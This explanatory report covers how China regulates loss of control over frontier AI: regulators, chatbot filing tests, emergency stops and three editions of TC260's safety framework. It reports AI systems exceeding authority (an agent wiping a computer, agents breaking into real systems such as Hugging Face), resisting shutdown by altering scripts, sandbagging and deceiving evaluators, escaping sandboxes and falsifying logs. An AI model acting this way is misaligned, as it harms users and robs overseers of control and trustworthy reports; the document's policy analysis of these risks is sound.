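# How China Regulates the Risk of Losing Control of Frontier AI, and Its Plans for Emergency Shutdown

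## What does "loss of control" mean in Chinese policy, and who writes the rules?

China governs artificial intelligence through laws, ministry rules, technical standards and policy papers. Its early AI rules dealt mainly with the content that systems generate. Since 2024, Chinese officials and standards drafters have also warned that people may become unable to direct, correct or stop an advanced AI system. They call this danger 失控 (shīkòng), or "loss of control", and since 2025 they have recommended emergency stops as one defence against it. The term covers two different things, and the rules are hard to understand without separating them.

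A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions with tools, rather than only answering questions. In May 2026, three government bodies issued a policy paper on agents, the Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents (the Agent Opinions), which defines them as "intelligent systems with autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution" (translation by the newsletter Sinocism). *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (周, 王 and 李, 2026), a Xinhua report, describes a plant in Nanjing belonging to the telecoms company ZTE, where agents decide which crate should reach which point on the production line, and when. The report also gives survey figures showing that 40.3% of Chinese companies had adopted agents by the first half of 2026, up from 17.3% at the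 end of 2024.

A circuit breaker (熔断) is a mechanism that halts a system, or part of it, when a set condition is met. The term comes from electrical engineering, and stock exchanges use it for the automatic pause in trading after a sharp fall. One-click control (一键管控) is a single command that lets a person stop or take over a system in an extreme situation.

### Two meanings of 失控

In its more everyday sense, "loss of control" means that an agent exceeds its authority. Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, described a case at the 2026 China National Computer Congress. One of his students asked an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain any damage. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead, and all the data on the machine was lost. *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (李, 2026), the China Youth Daily report of the case,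 contains no technical detail, so it is unclear whether the agent broke out of the sandbox or never worked inside it.

Other Chinese bodies describe the same kind of failure in more general terms. In November 2026, the China Industrial Internet Research Institute included "unauthorized autonomous action" in a list of ten agent risks, as 人民网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026) reported. The institute meant an agent that finds and uses credentials with higher permissions to finish its task, without asking the user. This leaves no record of approval, and the action may be as drastic as a deletion. Wei Tao, chief technology security officer of the payments company Ant Group, said at the same congress where Xu spoke that agents are clever but naive, and easy to mislead. He added that they take instructions in natural language, which is too ambiguous to define the exact limits of their authority.

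The other meaning is that an AI system gathers resources and power against human wishes. The standard example is hypothetical. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, described it in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), the first of three annual editions. An AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try "to seize control from humans". A few pages earlier, TC260 used "loss of control" for a much more ordinary problem, in which AI systems in finance, energy or traffic go wrong after improper use or an outside attack.

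China seems to have no settled definition of "loss of control". Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual glossary from a Tsinghua University research centre, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature and proposed one. Under this definition, control is lost when a system fails to operate in line with the objectives that humans intended, or when humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Either condition is enough, so the definition covers an agent that wipes a disk against its user's intentions, even if the user can switch it off a second later, as well as a system that nobody can switch off, even if it has so far done nothing wrong.

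The glossary also records a third usage, which applies to knowledge. TC260 has written of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that terrorists might obtain it through an AI system. The danger in this case comes from people misusing a system that still works and follows instructions.

In English-language writing on AI safety, "loss of control" usually refers to the power-seeking scenario, but a Chinese official who promises to prevent 失控 ("loss of control") may well be talking about a phone assistant. In the *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), an official from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, explained the Agent Opinions to reporters. The official listed "behavioral loss-of-control" alongside privacy leaks and unauthorized actions, as a product of agents' autonomy and high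 permissions. That part of the Q&A does not discuss any threat to humanity. The frequency of the word in official texts is therefore a poor measure of how much Beijing worries about catastrophe.

But the two meanings overlap. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that kept working after being told to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. These models were trying to finish a task, so they belong with the agents that exceed their authority. But a system that sought power against human wishes would also need to be able to resist shutdown. A speaker at the computer congress combined the two concerns in four prohibitions: an AI may not set its own ultimate goals, approve its own evolution, expand its own resources or raise its own permissions. The rule about permissions would have covered the student's computer, while the other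 three address the larger concern about systems that seek power.

### Halting a system and suspending a service

"Shutdown" is ambiguous too. It can mean a technical act on running software or a legal act against a company.

A system-level stop is a technical measure that ends a process, cuts a network connection, or withdraws the passwords and permissions an agent uses. The operator can trigger it by hand, or software can trigger it at some threshold, and it may take effect within seconds. Circuit breakers and one-click control are both stops of this kind. The second edition of TC260's framework includes them as measures for "extreme situations", according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The Agent Opinions support related tools that would detect non-compliant behaviour by an agent, intervene, block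 it and help the system recover.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services let regulators order a provider to suspend its service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. The provider must then withdraw the product from its users, but the order does not itself stop any computation. The model remains on the company's servers, and an agent halfway through a task on a customer's network continues until someone stops it. A circuit breaker can stop the computation, but it does not legally suspend the service. It can trip and reset without any official knowing, and the company can resume business at once.

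A suspension order works only if a company is able and willing to obey it, so it is weak against a model that anyone can download and run. A technical stop depends on the system being unable to tamper with it, and the shutdown-script reports are a reason not to assume this.

### Who does what

The CAC comes closest to being the lead regulator. It oversees online information, algorithms, content security and data. It also runs the filing system (备案), the registration and safety review that a public generative AI service must pass before launch. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the primary clearance mechanism for such services. The CAC built its powers around controlling information, and now also steers work on loss of control. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, which suggests that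 information control has been a priority for the agency.

Two technical bodies, TC260 and CNCERT, work under the CAC. TC260 drafts most of the standards on AI safety. It cannot fine or suspend anyone, but it decides much of what "safe" means in practice. Its AI safety working group, WG9, met in Shanghai in May 2026 with over 350 representatives from more than 200 organizations to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, deals with network security incidents. It also organized the drafting of the framework's second edition, according to the CAC's announcement in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The official notice of the third edition, 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists a CAC research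 academy and a CAC data centre among the drafters, but not CNCERT.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and much of the work on technical standards. Unlike the CAC, it also has control over hardware, because phones and other telecoms devices need its approval before they can connect to public networks. In November 2026 MIIT extended that process to devices with a preinstalled agent. *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026) lists the new requirements, including a risk assessment and, before a company upgrades the agents on devices already in use, an expert review.

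The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning commission, coordinates investment and computing infrastructure. It issued the Agent Opinions with the CAC and MIIT. It can block deals, though it is not a technical agency. In spring 2026, the foreign-investment review office housed in the NDRC blocked the sale of the agent company Manus to a foreign buyer and ordered the parties to unwind it, as China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) funds research and shapes innovation policy. One of its vice ministers has represented China at international AI safety meetings, including the 2025 meeting in Paris.

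The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) runs the police. It investigates cybercrime, protects critical information infrastructure and enforces the graded protection system, which requires organizations to secure their networks according to how much harm a failure would do. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the intelligence service and covers threats to the state. Both have deep expertise in cyber operations and would presumably play a major role if an AI system caused a serious incident, though little about their work on frontier AI is public.

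The last organization is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its founders presented in February 2025 around the Paris summit. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and has no regulatory power. Any testing happens inside the member institutions, although outsiders often take CnAISDA for the Chinese counterpart of the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI models.

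Asia Society concludes that no Chinese body both specializes in evaluating the risks of frontier models and has authority across all the fields they touch. The specialists who understand the models best work outside the agencies that can give orders. Asia Society sees the same gap in the United States. Because it was looking for counterparts for American negotiators, fragmentation looks especially bad in its analysis. A Chinese company that wants to launch a chatbot knows it has to deal with the CAC. The gap matters more for models outside the filing system, such as a dangerous one that a laboratory has trained but not yet offered to the public.

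### From statute to policy opinion

These bodies issue texts of very different legal weight. In order of legal force, from strongest to weakest, they are:

| Instrument | Issuer | Effect on a company |
|---|---|---|
| Statute (法律) | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding |
| Administrative regulation (行政法规) | State Council, the central government | Binding, but must not conflict with a statute |
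| Departmental rule (部门规章) | One or more ministries, or agencies such as the CAC | Binding within the limits that higher law sets |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | State standards authorities | Binding technical requirements |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | State standards authorities, with drafts from committees such as TC260 | Voluntary, unless a rule or regulator relies on it |
| Technical practice guide (实践指南) | TC260's secretariat | Voluntary |
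| Framework (框架) | TC260 | Voluntary |
| Policy opinion (意见) | State Council or ministries | Directs officials; creates no direct duty for companies |

China has no general AI statute, although the State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on AI legislation. Much of what Chinese bodies have written about loss of control is in the lower half of the table, but legal rank is only a rough guide to influence. A policy opinion from three powerful agencies comes last because a company cannot breach it, yet it carries more political weight than anything a standards committee publishes.

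Recommended standards are voluntary, but ignoring one is risky because regulators and customers can use it to judge whether a company has met a vaguer legal duty. The series on how agents identify and connect to one another, published in June 2026, carries even less formal weight, because its GB/Z prefix marks it as technical guidance. But in *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (祝, 2026), a deputy head of the institute that promotes the series described it as setting an entry threshold for the industry.

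The standards committee uses practice guides to show companies how it would like them to carry out the law, and large companies often know the contents early because they help write them. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group all helped write the January 2026 draft on the safe use of AI, part of TC260's series *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026).

A framework shows companies what regulators are likely to measure them against. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview about the third edition, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that the text is not compulsory, but regulators can use it as a yardstick, and a company that follows it may also earn more trust from users. A framework can also lead to firmer requirements. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 published a draft plan for the supporting standards four months after the first edition, and that standards on labelling AI-generated content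 were in force by the following autumn. But the CAC already had rules and years of practice in regulating content, so standards for circuit breakers may not follow as quickly.

Companies can use a policy opinion to see where binding rules may come next. The Agent Opinions, for instance, support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, so a company that sells agents to hospitals should start preparing before those standards are final.

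Companies also make voluntary commitments. 科技日报's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) reported that 20 organizations, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Ant Group, launched a self-regulation pact for agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026. The pact is not part of the legal hierarchy, but one of the 20 organizations is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT.

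## How does China control what AI models say?

China controls what AI models say mainly by making companies responsible for the output. A company must test its chatbot before the public can use it, give the results to the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and stop and report illegal content once the service is running. The CAC built this system in stages from 2022, and each new rule reused parts of the one before.

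### From news feeds to chatbots

The first stage dealt with software that selects content. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover news feeds, short videos, search rankings and online shops. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西, 2026), an overview by the law firm Han Kun, companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and may not exploit their habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. If an algorithm has "public opinion properties" or a capacity for social mobilisation, its provider must also assess its safety and file it with the regulator. This duty later became central to AI regulation. The phrase is broad and could easily cover a chatbot open to the general public.

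In January 2023, the rules on "deep synthesis" extended the filing requirement to software that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual people. The rules dealt mainly with authenticity, and they also applied to companies that supply the underlying technology to others.

The CAC published draft rules for chatbots in April 2023, and in July seven government bodies issued the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads false and harmful information. Other provisions cover discrimination, intellectual property and privacy. Under Article 9, providers are legally responsible for their chatbots' answers as producers of online content.

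App stores were already enforcing the earlier rules. On 31 July 2023, a leading app store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* by the Han Kun lawyers 解石坡 and 赵攀 (2023). The operator told developers that they lacked the licences required in China and referred them to the deep synthesis rules.

Labelling became stricter on 1 September 2025, when the mandatory national standard GB 45438-2025 took effect. It describes explicit labels for AI-generated content, which people can see or hear, such as a line of text on an image, and implicit labels, which are stored in the file's data, where software can read them. Labels matter most once content circulates outside the chatbot. In February 2026, regulators acted against false information spread without AI labels, according to a monthly digest from the law firm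 Merits & Tree.

### Taking one chatbot through filing

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained its own text chatbot and wants to offer it to the public. Two technical documents describe the tests for such a chatbot. The first is TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003. TC260 then developed it into the second, a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued this standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and it took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard, but its introduction lists filing among the tasks it supports.

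The company has to file twice, once with the central CAC for its algorithms and once through the provincial office for its generative AI service (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*). A company that only connects its app to someone else's filed model can use an easier process called registration (登记), which local offices handle.

**Training data.** The company first samples each source, such as a web domain or an open dataset, and may not collect data from it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It samples again after collection, then filters everything it intends to use. For the assessment, people check at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be clean, and software checks at least 10% of all the data, of which 98% must be clean. TC260-003 also bars companies from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules.

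A chatbot's answer is "clean" if it has none of 31 listed risks. Eight concern socialist core values, nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations, and seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply mainly to sensitive uses such as medical advice.

**Keywords.** The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it should update every week. The list must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political risks and 100 for each form of discrimination. These minimums total only 2,500, so the company chooses most of the list itself.

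**Test questions.** Next, the company writes three banks of questions and updates them monthly. The first has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. The second has at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse to answer. The third has at least 500 that it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything remotely political. These include questions about China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs".

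The table shows the minimum requirements, with invented results for the Guangzhou chatbot.

| Test | Questions in bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers, checked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% clean | 930 clean (93%): pass |
| Safety of answers, checked by software | Same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% clean | 915 clean (91.5%): pass |
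| Questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 288 refused (96%): pass |
| Questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 18 refused (6%): fail |

The chatbot fails this part of the assessment because it has to pass every test and it refused three harmless questions too many. The engineers might make it less cautious. If it then refuses only 12 of the harmless questions but also only 283 of the forbidden ones, it fails again, because it refused two fewer forbidden questions than required. To pass, it has to get better at telling harmless questions from forbidden ones.

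The pass marks are less strict than they look. A chatbot can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. The 90% pass mark applies to all the risks combined, so a chatbot can do badly on one of them and still pass. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them, and a chatbot that got them all wrong would lose only 2.5 percentage points. The refusal test might catch the problem, but it too has a single overall pass mark. A chatbot can also pass by chance when the sample is small. One that would refuse 93% of all forbidden questions should still reach 95% on a sample of 300 about one time in ten, so a company that kept drawing new samples would eventually pass.

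Under TC260-003, the company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. The assessment report must state whether the service meets each requirement. If it does not meet one, the company can argue that another measure achieves the same effect or explain how it plans to comply, so a failed test does not automatically end the application. A self-assessment must be signed by the company's legal representative and the people in charge of the safety and legal parts, though one person may sign in two of these roles.

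Guangzhou's official filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the rest of the procedure. The company gets a form from the provincial CAC office and returns it with the safety report, user agreement, privacy policy, annotation rules, blocked keywords and test questions. It also provides test accounts, some with its added moderation switched on and some with it off, so officials can see what the model produces without the filters. The national standard's 90% requirement also applies to this unfiltered output. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs its own tests, which should make it harder for a company to pass by luck. If the chatbot passes, the file goes to the national CAC for a second review. If the provincial office rejects the filing, the company has to change the documents or the model and resubmit, but if the national CAC rejects it, the company has to start the filing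 again.

In Beijing, the filing process takes about two months on average, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), a short report on a city government press conference.

**Launch.** If the national review succeeds, the CAC issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list. The company must then display the model's name and number in the app or on its product page. The list had 346 entries by the spring of 2025, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot (China Daily, *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China*, 2025). It had 748 by the end of that year (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). By 31 October 2026, there were 1,245 filed services, plus 955 registered applications (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*,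 2026). The newest entries include three services that run on phones. The national standard requires such services to have a safety module on the device that checks output against a keyword list and keeps logs.

The company's duties continue after filing. It must assess the chatbot again after every important update and employ enough people to monitor a service of its size. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in the introduction to its English translation of the standard that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

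### Stopping and reporting illegal content

Once the service is running, Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar means, and report to the authorities. The article sets no deadline in hours or days. For example, if the Guangzhou chatbot started generating a false story about a bank collapse, the company might block the answer within minutes and then retrain the model so that the story did not reappear in different words.

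A provider's second duty is to act when it finds people using its service for illegal activities. It must warn them, limit what they can do, or suspend or close their accounts, and then keep the records and report the activity. TC260-003 also made companies act against users who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each company choose its own limit, which it must announce.

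This "stop" is much narrower than a circuit breaker, because the provider has to stop only a particular kind of output and the model can keep serving everyone else. The requirement also applies to illegal content or illegal use, so it would not clearly cover an agent that ignored a lawful user's instructions and deleted their files.

Regulators can inspect a service at any point after launch. Article 19 requires the provider to explain where its training data came from, how people labelled the data and how its algorithms work, and to give inspectors technical help. If regulators find a violation, they first apply existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws don't cover the violation, Article 21 lets regulators issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order a correction. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct the problem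 or the case is serious. The final version dropped the April 2023 draft's fines and its power to end a service permanently, according to PwC's August 2023 briefing on the Interim Measures.

The CAC also runs broad clean-up campaigns. According to Merits & Tree's July 2026 digest, the first phase of one campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information.

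### What these tests cannot detect

In every test in the table, the chatbot gets a question and a person or a program judges the answer. This method suits a system whose main product is text. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang describe the Interim Measures as aimed particularly at risks to "information content safety and security", and a large bank of questions is a reasonable way to test for those risks.

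Checking what a model says works badly for agents, because the harm may come from a series of actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a company server. The agent lists the files, finds a large folder of backups, discovers it lacks permission to delete them, looks up an administrator's password in a settings file, deletes the folder and reports that the job is done. None of its messages contains subversion, discrimination or false information, so a keyword filter would find nothing. To catch the problem, testers would have to give the agent tools and a realistic environment, record each action and compare it with the agent's permissions. GB/T 45654-2025 describes no such test. It requires companies to check for backdoors, watch for malicious inputs and have emergency measures for the model, but it gives no method for testing whether a person can interrupt a task already under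 way.

Refusal tests have a different weakness because they measure whether a model will answer a dangerous question, not whether it knows enough to answer. A model might refuse all 300 forbidden questions and still give detailed help to someone who gets around its refusals. Written questions are also a poor way to detect a model that deceives its testers.

TC260 addressed some of these dangers in February 2024, a little over six months before it published the first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework. In the general provisions of TC260-003, it told providers to watch the long-term risks of generative AI and to "exercise caution" toward systems that may be able to deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. The same sentence mentions malware and biological and chemical weapons.

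But the warning had little practical force, because it appears in chapter 4 of the document and the assessment only has to cover chapters 5 to 8. A company could therefore receive the best result, "requirements fully met", without testing for deception or self-replication. The 2025 national standard, which companies now use for filing, does not mention such risks. TC260 may have thought that the warning belonged in the Framework, which covers them at greater length.

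Under Article 2, the Interim Measures also do not apply to a company or laboratory that develops a model, or uses one internally, without offering it to the public in mainland China. A model could write code and run experiments inside its developer's network for months before anyone had to file it. Some researchers have proposed turning filing into a checkpoint for dangerous capabilities, but that would require testing models earlier as well as differently. In July 2026, the state standards authorities commissioned a separate mandatory standard on the basic safety of agent applications, according to a weekly industry digest from a Chinese engineering research centre for industrial control security.

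## How did loss of control enter China's official risk documents?

In September 2024, TC260 published a list of 26 AI risks. The last was that AI might escape human control in the future. Two years later, in the third edition of the same document, TC260 described models that had already resisted shutdown, hidden their abilities from testers and broken into outside computer systems.

Loss of control became a regular part of China's official risk documents only with the annual AI Safety Governance Framework. Before that, TC260 had mentioned the danger only in passing. It raised the possibility of algorithms improving themselves in a 2019 white paper and included a brief warning in TC260-003 in February 2024.

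### Who wrote the three editions

TC260 wrote all three editions under the CAC's guidance and released them during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, on 9 September 2024, 15 September 2025 and 14 September 2026. It wrote the first to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 proposal for international cooperation on AI, and all three have official English texts. But Sheehan and Singer think the second edition was mainly for readers in China. TC260 launched it at a domestic event rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first edition had already led to Chinese standards.

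The second edition's acknowledgments list government-linked technical organizations, research labs, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. Some of the companies that would have to build new controls therefore helped write the warnings.

Geopolitechs sees the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy without rushing out new binding rules. The updates also let the drafters respond to events faster than they could through a statute, which can take years. In 2026, the September framework seems to have included an incident from July.

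### 2024: the last item on the list

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists 26 risks. Thirteen are inherent in the technology, such as biased algorithms, poisoned training data and unreliable output. The other 13 arise when people use AI, and TC260 sorts them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks.

"Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" is the third of three ethical risks. The other two are that AI may deepen discrimination and that it may unsettle the traditional social order, including people's views on employment, fertility and education. Loss of control is an odd fit for this category, because an AI that copied itself and sought power would be primarily a security problem, and the cause might lie more in the system than in how people used it.

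TC260 covered the scenario in a single sentence, with no example, probability or explanation of how an AI would get from one step to the next. The Chinese text is also more tentative than the English, in which TC260 wrote that "there is a risk" of AI trying to seize control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, renders the same passage as a possibility that "could not be ruled out".

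The countermeasures did little to address loss of control. For ethical risks, TC260 recommended two technical measures. Developers should filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and AI systems in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, should have efficient emergency controls. Emergency controls could help if an AI system in a power station went wrong, but the recommendation covers systems based on where they are used rather than what they can do, so it would not apply to a very capable model inside a laboratory. The document came closer to the problem with a proposal to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", but it did not specify the threshold.

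### 2025: a sudden leap

In the second edition, TC260 kept the scenario and added a way it might begin. As The Straits Times describes the text, AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power.

A sudden leap in a model's abilities would make preparation much harder. If the abilities grow slowly, the developer may notice warning signs, such as a model that tries to copy itself and fails, and add protections before a later version succeeds. After a leap, the developer would learn little about the new model from tests on the previous one, so the protections would already have to be in place. This may help explain why TC260 recommended circuit breakers and one-click control in the same edition.

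TC260 also reorganized the list, which now had nearly 30 risks, and added a third category, "derivative" risks, for AI's wider effects on society. Geopolitechs puts self-awareness beyond human control in this category, alongside job losses and data centres' electricity use. Its summary dates the category to the first edition, but that edition has only two categories. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng also treats derivative risks as new in the second edition, in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

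In the second edition, TC260 also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The first edition's four principles covered innovation and safety, agile governance, the combination of technology with management, and international cooperation. The new principle was more important than the new category because a principle applies to the whole document, so loss of control was no longer only one entry in a long list. Loss of control also came first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI. In a passage that Sheehan and Singer quote, TC260 called for a system of human control at critical stages, so that people "retain the final decision-making authority".

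In a later commentary on the CAC's website, an expert wrote that the new principle was meant to guard against loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development, according to The Straits Times. The expert also referred to a possible scenario of "AI breaking loose". In an explainer that Sheehan and Singer cite, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, counted the discussion of extreme risks among the most important changes because it brought existential risks from AI into policy considerations. Hong's examples were people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI evolving behaviour that nobody can control.

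The CAC chose to publish the commentary about AI escaping human control, so it was evidently comfortable with readers taking the principle in its most serious sense. However, such commentaries are not binding, and scholars can emphasize whatever interests them.

### 2026: behaviour that departs from expectations

The third edition lists a risk called "behaviour that departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期). TC260 explains that a model trying to complete a task may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorization, and get around safeguards. It may also deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

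The only element of the 2024 scenario left in this description is that the AI acquires outside resources on its own. In 2024 this was a step towards taking control from humans, whereas in 2026 the model does it to finish a job that someone gave it. TC260 does not mention self-awareness, self-replication or a desire for power here, and the description does not depend on them. This makes the risk much easier to investigate, because an engineer can check whether a model used a password without permission, while there is no agreed test for whether a machine is self-aware.

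TC260 supports the item with a box on "unintended autonomous behaviour", which gives three examples. The first is the reports of models tampering with their shutdown scripts. In the second, models recognized that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. In the third, models trying to raise their test scores exploited flaws in the test environment, escaped from it and broke into real systems outside.

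According to TC260, behaviour like this creates problems for the controllability of AI systems, their "interruptibility" (可中断性), and the validity of safety tests. Interruptibility means that a person can stop a system while it is working, which an off switch alone does not guarantee. Suppose an agent is paying 1,000 invoices. After 400, its operator notices that it is paying the wrong suppliers and runs the shutdown script. If the agent has rewritten the script to do nothing, the operator may see a message that the command has run while the payments continue. An inspector who looked only at the system's design would still approve it, because it has an off switch.

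Hidden abilities are a particular problem for regulators. If regulators required extra safeguards for any model that could complete 50 of 100 hacking exercises, a model that could complete 70 could avoid the safeguards by detecting the test and completing only 30. A test of interruptibility could fail in the same way, because a model might stop on command when it detected signs of a test but ignore the command at other times.

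TC260 also warns, under the risks of using AI, that an agent with a legitimate task may form the intention to attack a computer system on its own and carry out the attack. In a severe case, this could cause large-scale security incidents without warning. A second box refers to research and tests in which advanced models repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks, escaped the limits of the test environment and connected to outside networks. The first edition covered only cyberattacks in which a person chose the target and AI made the attack easier.

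In the preface, TC260 writes that AI is already showing a "self-accelerating" tendency, in which models learn, optimize and improve themselves. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, where an AI system helps to build a better one, which then helps to build the next one faster. TC260 is concerned that the speed and direction of progress might go beyond what people can foresee and control, and it calls for "attention and vigilance". In 2025 the committee had imagined a sudden future leap, but it now describes a process that has already begun. The preface cites no evidence for this, while the box on autonomous behaviour at least refers to reports.

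### The incidents behind the box

TC260 attributes its examples to "industry reports" without naming any model, company or date. The break-ins are the easiest to identify because a well-known case had happened two months earlier.

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a large website for sharing AI models. The agents were taking part in cybersecurity training and were supposed to stay within set limits. On 21 September, a UN scientific panel on AI reviewed the case in its first thematic brief, whose title referred to the risk of losing human control. According to CCTV News (央视新闻), the panel found that the AI broke out of its isolated environment, deceived evaluators and tried to cover up its cheating, and that no human had ordered any of these steps.

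The panel published its brief a week after the third edition came out, so TC260 must have learned of the incident some other way. The case still fits the box closely, because it involved an escape from a test environment, a break-in at a real company, and an attempt to hide cheating, which resembles TC260's example of models that conceal their actions. The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face said it analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

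Chinese models have escaped from tests too. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the sandbox in which the British government's AI Security Institute was testing it. TC260 therefore had a Chinese example a month before it published, though it is unclear whether its drafters used it.

Chinese researchers have also tried to reproduce the behaviour. In October 2026, Hu Naying, who works on AI safety governance at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), described the academy's tests in the newspaper Xinhua Daily Telegraph. Under certain conditions, some frontier models went beyond their authorization and attacked real systems. Hu did not name the models or give the number of tests, so it is impossible to tell how often this happened.

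Hu's article also covers cases that companies and research institutions had disclosed. One model suspected that its target was a real system, but concluded that the target was part of the test and carried on. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports similar behavior by Claude models. A misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Another model in Hu's article created a false identity to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and altered its activity records when someone questioned it.

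Hu nevertheless warned against reading too much into these incidents, which do not show that AI in general is out of control or conscious. In some tests the developers had switched off the safeguards that protect ordinary users, so the results do not translate directly into everyday risk. A model that finds the answers to a test online has also done far less harm than one that breaks into a working computer system, even if both were cheating. Hu concluded that risk is spreading from harmful content to harmful actions, and that safety measures have not kept up with AI's abilities.

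### How far has the risk risen?

The table compares what TC260 wrote in each edition and where it put the danger.

| Edition | Wording | Place among the risks | Place among the principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Future AI may acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control | Last of 26, under ethical risks | None |
| 2.0 (September 2025) | A sudden "leap" in intelligence may come first; AI may then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power | Under derivative risks, a new category | New fifth principle: "trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
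| 3.0 (September 2026) | Models may take permissions without authorization, deceive evaluators, hide abilities and refuse instructions | Fourth on the list, under model risks; related dangers under application and derivative risks | Fifth principle kept, with misbehaving agents as its example |

Disobedient behaviour rose from 26th place to fourth because TC260 now regards it as a defect in the model, like "hallucination", in which a model makes things up, and expects developers to deal with it as one. TC260 does not rank risks by severity. Its list starts with flaws in the technology, continues with problems in use and ends with effects on society. Hallucination comes first in the third edition, though TC260 can hardly think it worse than a model that breaks into other people's computers.

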